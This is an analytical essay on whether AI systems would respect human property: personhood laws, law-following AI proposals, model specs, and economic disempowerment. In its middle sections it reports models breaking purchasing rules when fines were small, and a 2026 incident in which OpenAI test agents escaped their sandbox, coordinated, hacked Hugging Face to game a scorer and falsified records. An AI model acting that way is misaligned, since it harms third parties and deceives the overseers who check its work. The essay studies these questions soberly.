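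They would rather grant rights too early than too late. Weak AIs could do little harm with rights, and giving up some of the profit from their work would show stronger AIs that humans meant to cooperate. But people would be accepting a smaller share before they knew whether the AIs would ever have been dangerous without rights.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states are instead moving to deny AI legal personhood, the ability to hold rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to do this since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills. Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. It excludes AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

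The early laws were hardly about AI. Idaho's also denied personhood to animals and parts of the environment, and AI Frontiers describes AI as almost an afterthought in the debate at the time. Newer bills address AI directly. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that the bill would bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts or running companies, and would hold the humans behind them responsible for any harm they caused. The sponsor also cites the religious doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. In March 2026, the Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 for a bill whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

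Salib and Goldstein's proposal would have to address that worry about liability. A company might put a risky business in the name of an AI with no savings, leaving victims with nobody who could pay them damages. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable even if the AI had its own rights.

The new laws change little for now, because AIs already have no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising any. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws don't address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which can itself own property, make contracts and sue. An AI in charge of a company might therefore have much of what Salib and Goldstein propose without being a legal person, although Ohio's bill is meant to prevent this.

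The laws could protect people from marginalisation by keeping AI earnings in human hands, at least while humans can enforce them. But they also make it harder to offer an AI a peaceful way to pursue its goals. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that none of the laws and bills it examined had an expiry date or required a scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have kept its ban but made legislators vote on it again after ten years. On Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, an AI might be more willing to trust humans under a temporary ban than a permanent one, because it would still have some prospect of gaining property peacefully and legally.

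## Training AI systems to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties on AI agents much as it does on people, and require developers to build agents that reliably obey the law. An agent could have these duties without having any rights, so a state could forbid AI systems to steal property without letting them own it. The proposal is also compatible with AI rights, and Salib, who wants AIs to own property, helped O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

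Fear of punishment protects people only while someone can punish the AI, and trade protects them only while they have something to sell. A trained disposition to obey the law might outlast both. In the earlier model of a seizure, let *ℓ* be the fraction of its wealth that an AI would give up to avoid breaking the law. It then robs humans only if

*s*/(1 − *s*) > *k* + *d* + *p* + *ℓ*.

For a single dominant AI, *k*, *d* and *p* are all close to zero, so *ℓ* is the only protection. If *ℓ* is 2 percent, the AI leaves people's property alone when they own 1 percent of all wealth but takes it when they own 10 percent. If the AI treats the law as an absolute limit, it won't steal however large the gain. Such an AI would be partly aligned, since it would refuse to steal even though it might want nothing except paperclips.

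### Henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AIs with "AI henchmen". A henchman is loyal to the person it works for and breaks the law whenever that serves that person's interests. It would often seem law-abiding, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. People obey the law partly from fear and partly from respect for it, so an AI that obeyed only from fear might well break the law more readily than people do.

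In one of the article's invented cases, set in 2028, an AI agent working for a criminal gang notices that a 16-year-old's $1,000 of cryptocurrency is now worth over $100,000. It finds out who he is and threatens to send faked pictures of him to everyone he knows unless he hands over 90 percent. A law-following agent would refuse the gang's order. In another, a president orders military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. O'Keefe and colleagues think their argument is strongest for government work, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held to account afterwards.

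Human employees already have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and a clerk who forges a cheque because his boss told him to is still guilty of forgery. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, quotes O'Keefe and colleagues as saying that the law of agency developed on the assumption that agents remain accountable for their own violations.

Many customers might prefer a henchman, since every legal limit on an agent restricts what it can do for its principal. The article therefore suggests penalties for people who develop or use henchmen. It also suggests that, in some high-stakes settings, people should have to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. So even this proposal starts with fear of punishment, but it relies on the fear of developers and users, who are much easier to punish than a superintelligence.

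### Which laws, and who interprets them

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an AI obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, as well as basic tort law, which lets people sue for harm to themselves or their property. These laws would cover theft, fraud and vandalism. The researchers don't insist that an AI obey every law, and they leave open which others to include and how much risk of breaking the law an AI agent may run.

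Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and people disagree about whether an AI intends anything. For now, the article treats an AI as breaking the law if a human who acted in the same way would probably be breaking it.

In older proposals, programmers would translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect an agent to read the statutes and court decisions itself, keep up with changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The AI would therefore be the first to interpret the law, which could be dangerous for owners because a superintelligence would be a better lawyer than anyone who tried to correct it. If it decided that somebody's title to her house was void, she would need a court that could overrule it. Georgia's officials had their own reading of the Cherokee treaties and kept to it after the Supreme Court disagreed. An AI disposed to obey court rulings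 would protect her better than one disposed to obey the law as it understood it.

A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's earlier, less formal version of the idea, objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That is probably right, but it assumes developers can make an AI follow human preferences. Law-following is most useful if they can't, which is also when it makes most sense to prefer law to shared values, as Hanson does.

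### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec's core as a chain of command, which determines whose instructions the models should follow when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one. Violating applicable laws is now among the main concerns of the root level, the highest level of authority, where only the Model Spec itself gives instructions. This should protect other people's property, since theft and trespass are illegal almost everywhere. But OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects down to the user level, so the spec as written lets a user tell a model to ignore side effects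 as long as it stays within the law.

Two other additions are relevant to property. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if its task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it is explicitly told otherwise.

OpenAI also narrowed its rule about law in early 2025. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz notes that models previously had to avoid promoting or facilitating illegal activity, whereas under the new version they had to avoid breaking the law themselves. Anthropic relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. An AI trained this way would presumably respect property because a good person does. It might cope better with cases that no rule covers, but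 its character would be harder to check, for the reason Grace gave about values.

These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models can fall short. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### An experiment with toner cartridges

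In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to buy toner for a simulated company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The models' standing instructions mentioned a state regulation on such purchases. The researchers varied the regulation's wording and penalty, and ran each combination 25 times with each model.

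When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still always complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 percent of the time. It again complied every time when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

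Gemini behaved much as a henchman would. Complying costs an extra $2,400, so a buyer that considers only money will obey when the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined exceeds $2,400. A $7,200 fine is enough if that chance is above one in three, but a $2,400 fine is never enough. No fine would deter an AI that can always evade the auditors, because its chance of being fined is zero. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of a daycare, where parents picked up their children late more often once there was a fine for it, because they treated the fine as a price.

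The five models that ignored the small fine are more encouraging, but pressure from users could sway them too. When the regulation had neutral wording and the fine was small, a user's mention of an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. An instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, then fully restored compliance in only one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

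Some of these results exaggerate how often the models broke the law. Across all wordings and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. But one of the three wordings said certification was not mandatory, so choosing a cheaper supplier in that case broke no law. The neutral wording, as the paper quotes it, mentioned an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000 without explaining what it required. The strict wording therefore gives the best evidence. With only 25 runs, small differences between models could be due to chance, but a fall from 100 to 34 percent is much too large for that.

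In 96 percent of the 6,743 violations the researchers classified, the model mentioned the regulation in the reasoning it gave, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the violations. But buying the wrong toner is a minor offence, and a model that does so might still refuse to rob anyone. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests a wider range of conduct by giving agents harmless requests and checking whether they break European Union law in carrying them out. It doesn't yet cover tasks with several steps, which give an agent more opportunities to break the law.

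### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they gained access to other third parties' systems.

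Three outside researchers, including Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

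OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. METR concluded a month later that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. On either account, Hugging Face was in roughly the position of the humans in Soares's argument, because it owned something useful for a goal unrelated to the company.

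The agents' response to the prospect of being caught counts against relying on penalties. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they expected the scorer to read the records of their actions. Instead of stopping, they looked for ways to falsify the records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built the check that the agents expected.

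At least one agent decided that what the others were doing was malicious, and took no part. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

We can't tell from these numbers how common such restraint is. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but most agents never found the others. On 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then exchanging messages took part. That group isn't typical either, because most of the agents that found it were already trying to cheat. METR also warns that its data missed a small part of the activity, and that it had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes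 it.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Nobody has yet fully explained the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's open questions about such incidents include whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

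The incident shows that a leading developer's AI does not always respect other people's property by default. It is weaker evidence about AIs in ordinary use, because the models were running under reduced safeguards in a test of hacking skill. OpenAI also says in its technical report that its safeguards for public products would have detected the attack. The agents did not try to keep what they had broken into, so their actions were closer to trespass than to expropriation.

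It is weaker still as evidence about a superintelligence. Developers might have much better training methods by the time one is built, and the agents in July were clumsy enough for people to find out what they had done. If a superintelligence were as willing to break in and cover its tracks, investigators might never obtain a record like the July agents' 70,000 messages.

### Losing property to a law-abiding AI

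Even if the training works and an AI never breaks a law, people could still lose what they own, because legislators wrote the laws for humans. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets, and a pensioner might then lose her savings without anybody having committed a crime. AIs could also legally buy land and build power stations on it until the stations' waste heat made the planet unliveable.

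An AI that followed the spirit of the law would avoid some of these problems, but it would need to understand what the people who made each rule cared about, and be willing to act on that even when the text didn't require it. Such an AI would be much closer to sharing human values than one that only refused to steal, and training it would probably be as hard as training an AI to share those values. Legislators could close the loopholes instead, but they would have to find them about as fast as the AIs did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

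An AI could also campaign to change the law, as in the earlier example of AIs voting to remove the oxygen. To prevent this, developers could train it to obey the law as it stood on a certain date. But then it wouldn't have to obey later laws that corrected mistakes or taxed AI earnings. Salib and Goldstein's ban on AIs buying political influence would help if it also covered a superintelligence that simply argued better than everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI in a democracy has a special reason to obey the laws because voters' representatives made them. That reason would be much weaker if AIs had done most of the persuading.

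Even without any new laws, an AI has to know whose law to follow. One country might order it to hand over a customer's records while another forbids it to release them. It could also move its business to a country that allowed what it wanted to do, so a single permissive government might be enough to let it avoid every other country's rules. Sometimes the government itself takes people's property. The Bolsheviks took the peasants' grain by decree, and AI officials trained to obey the law would have collected it. An AI that put constitutional rights first might refuse such an order where the constitution protects property, but Soviet Russia's constitution did not protect it.

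An AI can also usually obey the law without enforcing it. In many countries, someone who sees a burglar climbing through a neighbour's window has no legal duty to intervene. Likewise, a thousand AIs that never steal might do nothing to stop another AI from stealing. But if people employed law-following AIs as police, those AIs would defend a victim whether or not they feared being robbed next, which would fill a gap in Assadi's argument.

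### Further training and successors

Developers keep training their models, and later training could weaken a model's disposition to obey the law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes how agents receive rewards for completing tasks whether or not they followed the rules. If a model earns higher scores by ignoring the law, this kind of training may teach it to do so.

The same problem arises each time an AI designs another AI. An AI that only refuses to steal could build a successor that steals, because building it is not theft. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by creating a legal duty to ensure that AI agents follow the law. A law-following AI could not then knowingly build one that breaks the law. OpenAI's rule against using delegation to get around prohibitions has a similar effect.

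But a law-abiding AI might, by mistake, build a successor that doesn't care about the law. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on the disposition to obey the law intact, the chance that it survives 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. At 99.9 percent, it is about 95 percent. These figures assume that the chance is the same for every generation and that nobody repairs a fault. Older systems could inspect newer ones and correct them, which would improve the odds considerably. But the newer systems would be more capable than their inspectors, and one that had stopped caring about the law would have a reason to pass the inspection.

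## How much humans would keep if their property rights held

If AIs obeyed every property law, whether people could live as Hanson hoped would depend on what their savings could buy. He was optimistic in *Seek Peace, Not Values* because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above what people need to survive, so modest savings today could support many descendants. At 5 percent a year above inflation, for example, $10,000 becomes about $1.3 million in a century.

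Hanson had been equally hopeful in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He expected people who own land, or businesses that supply machines, to see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. He thought any small part of that wealth should let humans live comfortably "somewhere". That place might not be in a city, because he also imagined billions of tiny robots packed into the space of one skyscraper and paying rents most humans could not afford.

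Hanson accepted from the start that richer neighbours would outbid people for some things. His hope depends on how closely human wealth keeps up with economic growth, and on whether food and shelter become as hard to afford as a sea view.

### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 18 percent a year after spending while total wealth, including what AIs own, grows by 30 percent. The last column assumes that the price of necessities rises as fast as total wealth.

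| Year | Human wealth | Total wealth | Human share | Necessities that human wealth could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 34% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 27 | 190 | 13% | 0.14 |
| 30 | 143 | 2,620 | 5% | 0.05 |

After 30 years humans are 143 times as rich, but they own only about 5 percent of all wealth. They stop owning most of it after about six years, although nobody has stolen anything from them. If the economy doubled every month, which Hanson thinks possible, total wealth would grow as much in less than a year as it does here in 30.

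The two growth rates could differ because humans spend and pay taxes while AIs save what they earn. Suppose every investment returns 25 percent, and humans spend or pay in tax 7 percent of their wealth. If total wealth starts at 100, the AIs' part grows from 10 to 23.8 in the first year. Returns on what they already owned account for only 2.5 of that increase. The other 11.3 must come from elsewhere, mostly from wages they save. If humans owned the AIs, those wages would go to humans.

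Even if humans spent nothing, paid no tax and reinvested the full 25 percent, the human share would fall to about 23 percent if the AIs' wealth grew as before. Taxes reduce the human share only if the money leaves human ownership. A tax on one person that pays for another's pension does not change what humans own together.

The blogger Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the human share would shrink even if humans began by owning everything. He compares humans to the landowning aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who held most of the capital and controlled politics but lost that position within 100 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, often built by newcomers who needed little outside money. Investors could not have kept their share of wealth by buying a piece of everything for sale,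 because much of the growth was in firms that did not yet exist or did not sell shares.

Landlords also knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus as rent, but they did not know what a factory would earn on the same site, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. If AIs understood their businesses better than their human investors did, the AIs could likewise keep some of the gains.

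Beren calculates that if newcomers keep even 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves in 69 rounds. That would take about 1,700 years if a round lasted 25 years, but only 17 years if it lasted three months. He thinks newcomers keep much more than 1 percent in practice, since existing owners probably capture less than half of the value today.

He goes too far in calling it essentially mathematically impossible for the original owners to keep control unless they capture all the value, because money can also flow back to them. If humans lost 1 percent of their share in each round but a tax returned 1 percent of the AIs' share to them, the split would settle at half each. But somebody would have to keep collecting the tax, so humans would need political power as well as property.

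### Land, energy and food

If a person's wealth grows 143-fold over three decades while the price of necessities grows 2,620-fold, that wealth will buy about one-eighteenth as much food, heat and housing as before. Savings that could originally have supported a woman for 500 years would then support her for 27 years. After another three decades at the same rates, they would support her for 18 months. These figures overstate how long her savings would last, because she would have to spend more and more of her income on necessities and would have less to reinvest.

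Not all prices would rise like this. Medicine and entertainment might become very cheap, and AIs could build more power stations, but they could not easily make more land on Earth. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income. If that share stayed the same while income grew as fast as wealth, and the supply of resources did not grow, rents would also rise 2,620-fold. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect the share to approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, which would raise rents another twentyfold, though they say the share may stay low for a long time first.

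People could protect themselves by owning land. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If someone could grow all her food on her own land, the market price of food would not matter to her. But this would work only if she bought the land before rents rose and was never forced to sell it.

The horses in Hanson's own example could not protect themselves like this, because they owned nothing. When cars and tractors became cheap, a horse's work was soon worth less than its hay and stable cost. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

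A person with savings can eat without working, so she is safer than a horse that is no longer needed for work. But if the cost of living keeps growing faster than her savings, she will eventually run out of money. Marginalisation could therefore end in extinction even if every sale was voluntary and every court was honest.

In the example, if humans and AIs spent equal fractions of their wealth on Earth's land and sunlight, humans would hold about the same share of both as of all wealth. If crops turned 1 percent of sunlight into food, feeding eight billion people would take about 0.07 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The human share would not fall that low for about 75 years. Humans could also avoid a food shortage completely by setting aside enough farmland and never selling it. But many individuals could starve long before humanity as a whole ran short.

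### People who own nothing

Averages for humanity don't show how unevenly wealth is distributed. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households own, while the poorest half hold 1 percent. Poorer people who have wealth often hold much of it in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to make computers or robots.

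People in poor countries could do worse. On average, these countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because imported machines made their many workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end if machines can run without workers.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a friendly critic of Hanson, summarises Hanson's view of the future in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon expected people to keep getting richer, while Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep most people poor. In Caplan's version, robots have only their wages, which competition drives down to subsistence, while humans live well because they also own land, capital and robots. A human who owns none of these also has only wages to live on, and a human body may cost much more to maintain than a robot.

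She would need charity or public support, and there might be plenty of it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* imagines American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Once their wealth had doubled 16 times, the gift would come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If their wealth doubled every three months, that would take four years.

But the calculation measures wealth by how much it can buy of what humans need. If the prices of food and land doubled whenever the billionaires' fortunes did, the billionaires would be no wealthier by that measure. People without savings would also need a way to get food during those four years.

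### Losing wealth without theft

A government could legally ruin landowners by taxing the value of their land. Economists often recommend such a tax because owners can't move land abroad and the tax doesn't reduce the supply. Suppose AIs would pay 2,620 times today's rent for a woman's farm, and the government taxes 90 percent of that rental value. Her harvest would be no larger than before, so she would have to sell unless she had other income. An AI landowner would owe the same rate, so the tax might not alarm AI owners the way seizing land from humans would.

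Smaller changes would also add up. In the growth example, an extra annual tax of 2 percent on human wealth, spent to benefit AIs, would leave humans with 3 percent of all wealth after 30 years instead of 5 percent. Inflation of 10 percent a year would reduce the real value of cash and fixed-dollar pensions by 94 percent over the same period, though land and shares would mostly keep theirs.

Trammell and Patel want heavy taxes on capital and large inheritances to prevent extreme inequality among people. They also discuss forcing rich people to spend a minimum amount each year so that their fortunes don't outgrow everyone else's. These policies could save people who own nothing, but a government that mainly served AIs could use them to shrink human fortunes in general. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz describes aggressive wealth taxes as the "nice" way of not respecting private property, and asks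 why anyone would expect property rights to last indefinitely when even their defenders recommend such taxes.

People might also give their property away. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay posted on LessWrong, warns that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign over everything they own. Courts cancel contracts that rest on fraud or threats, but an AI might not need either if it was persuasive enough. People could put their assets in trusts that forbid a sale, but they would then depend on the trustee, which would probably be an AI too.

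How long the law would have to stay favourable to humans depends on how fast AIs think. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined a world run by "ems", computer copies of human brains that think much faster than humans. He called it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans would become the retirees of this world, protected because they shared its legal, financial and political systems with the ems.

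Caplan objected on Econlib, an economics website, that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. He estimated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be about 40 percent per human year. This assumes roughly 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39 percent). Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which might last a year or two.

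Hanson concedes most of Caplan's point in his reply. Caplan's 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and at 0.01 percent per generation the risk would be about 1 percent a year. Caplan also treats the risk as equal in every generation, although a custom that had survived 50 generations might be harder to overturn. But Caplan is right that human retirees would need the law to remain stable for thousands of years of em history. Human governments change their tax laws several times in a generation, so gradual losses through legal changes seem even harder to avoid than outright expropriation.

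### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why governments might stop protecting people even if no AI plotted against them. It argues that economies and states now serve human interests partly because they need humans to function. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the courts. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its workers too badly becomes poorer.

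If AIs did all this work, people could still vote, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so tend to respond less to them. AIs would take over the work through ordinary choices. A company that insisted on human supervision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept human commanders might fear one that used faster machines.

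Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be rich but have less and less influence over the economy, as in the growth example. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. People who can't heat their homes might still have cheap, excellent entertainment, such as endless virtual worlds to explore.

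The argument is a particular problem for proposals to tax AIs and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. The tax that stabilised the human share in the earlier calculation would last only as long as the government wanted to collect it on people's behalf.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on a similar scenario and classes it as an unintentional risk that many agents create together. Its pathway ends with people who have lost their jobs and cannot afford to survive. The paper says that because no single system causes the harm, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the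 process. They suggest at least measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans gradually lose power. That is a big assumption, because if half of all workers lost their jobs while people still controlled parliaments and armies, voters might well force governments to halt that progress. Competition between countries would make this harder, but not impossible. The outcome depends largely on whether people notice the danger while they can still act on it.

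The comparison with oil states is also only suggestive. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, although it was already one and still taxes its workers.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human labour. They argue that people can have power because others need them to produce things or because they can destroy things. Advanced technology could spread the power to destroy very widely, for example by making viruses easier to engineer. They would prefer a milder source of power that still gives people a say in how governments write laws and share out resources. They also think redistribution would become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings as an incentive to work.

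A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that a virus would mostly threaten people, while a state that ran on machines would be fairly safe from it. If people could do such damage, a self-interested state might want fewer of them moving around freely. It could decide that a small population of brains in vats was easier to protect. This seems a strong reply to the argument about destruction. It does not answer the point about redistribution, which matters only as long as democracy lasts.

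### Would today's owners inherit the future?

Trammell and Patel mainly ask which people would end up rich. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, this correction disappears. Capital's share of income, which has been 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, would then approach 100 percent.

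The people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything, provided they saved heavily and invested well. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives a simpler version of the argument. If everyone had equally good AI advisers, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would freeze. But small differences in saving would still change it. If one family's fortune grew by 30 percent a year and another's by 27 percent because it spent a little more, the ratio of the first fortune to the second would grow tenfold in a century.

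In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht discusses Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He writes that he kept losing track of the argument because it involves so many questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Ben Thompson, replying to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, hopes that people who make content will do well, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

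A more basic disagreement is whether AIs would own anything. Trammell and Patel treat AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and pass on to their children. Mowshowitz finds it funny that they consider charitable trusts a growing class of owner but not AIs. The contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. If AIs can own property and keep what they earn, how wealth is divided among human families may matter much less than how it is divided between humans and AIs. If they can't, all wealth could belong to people, but most people might have almost none.

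*On Owning Galaxies* argues that shares in AI companies would be worthless whether or not the AI was aligned. A misaligned superintelligence would keep the universe for itself, and one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

Alexander replied that companies might instead succeed in making an AI that follows a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Rich people and governments with a stake in the present order would influence its contents. The existing economy could then grow into the new one, partly because nobody had time to replace it.

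Some readers objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they don't reliably follow their specifications. Others thought a chief executive, or a company as a whole, might rewrite the specification for its own benefit. One reader pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which a small committee ends up overseeing the most powerful AI. He thought the committee would replace the shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists replaced aristocrats. Alexander answered that existing political and business leaders would make up the committee and might well keep money in use.

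His scenario shows that present ownership could still matter, but it requires developers to solve a hard technical problem and the people in charge to protect everyone else's shares. He agrees with *On Owning Galaxies* that people would obviously get nothing from a misaligned AI. That conclusion is too quick because, as another reader noted, the outcome depends on how the AI is misaligned. Assadi argues that AIs with no concern for people might still respect their property.

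Even if AIs respected human property titles on Earth, humans would struggle to enforce a claim to a galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not learn about it for millions of years. A coalition can enforce property rights only if its members find out about an attack in time to help. So today's AI investors might keep their houses but never be able to collect income from distant stars they own.

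### Is a tiny share of a vast economy a disaster?

A small share would not necessarily make anyone poor. Beren thinks humans will probably live much better during the transition than they do now, and that almost all might live in great abundance even as their share shrinks towards zero. In the growth example, people could buy 143 times as much of anything whose price stayed the same. If food and land prices stayed the same, a 5 percent share would make them richer than any population in history.

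Losing influence is harder to avoid. On Econlib, Caplan rejected Hanson's description of humans in the age of em as marginalised. He argued that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars, and that humans who owned most of the em economy would still ultimately be in charge. This is a good answer while humans own most of the economy, but in the growth example they would lose their majority after about six years. They would then be more like minority shareholders, who can be very rich and still be outvoted every time.

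Beren doubts that even majority owners would have much control. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would also be much smarter than the people they worked for. Owners might keep collecting dividends long after they had stopped making real decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists in these communities have better tools and larger audiences than before, and some of their work is remarkable, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Many people might find such a life good. But a group without influence can't protect its living standards. It couldn't, for instance, vote down a land tax or stop industry from overheating the planet.

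For anyone who cares about the whole future, what AIs would do with the share humans don't keep may matter most. Kulveit and colleagues imagine nearly all economic activity going into calculations that serve no human purpose. They call this an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's quality of life falls.

A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that a peaceful, gradual transfer to AIs is much less troubling if they deserve control of the future as much as human children do. He thought the old aristocracy could perhaps have delayed the Industrial Revolution by a few decades to keep its position, and few people today wish it had. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* similarly describes a peaceful world in which humans no longer monopolise control of the planet and share power with AIs to the benefit of both.

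The comparison with children is most convincing for AIs that have experiences and want things people can recognise as worthwhile. Caplan similarly says that Hanson's losing interest in biological humans once there are trillions of ems makes sense only if the ems are really conscious. Ems would at least be copies of human minds. An AI that wanted only paperclips could respect everyone's property rights, pay its taxes and leave people very comfortable, and still turn the other 95 percent of the world's wealth into paperclips.
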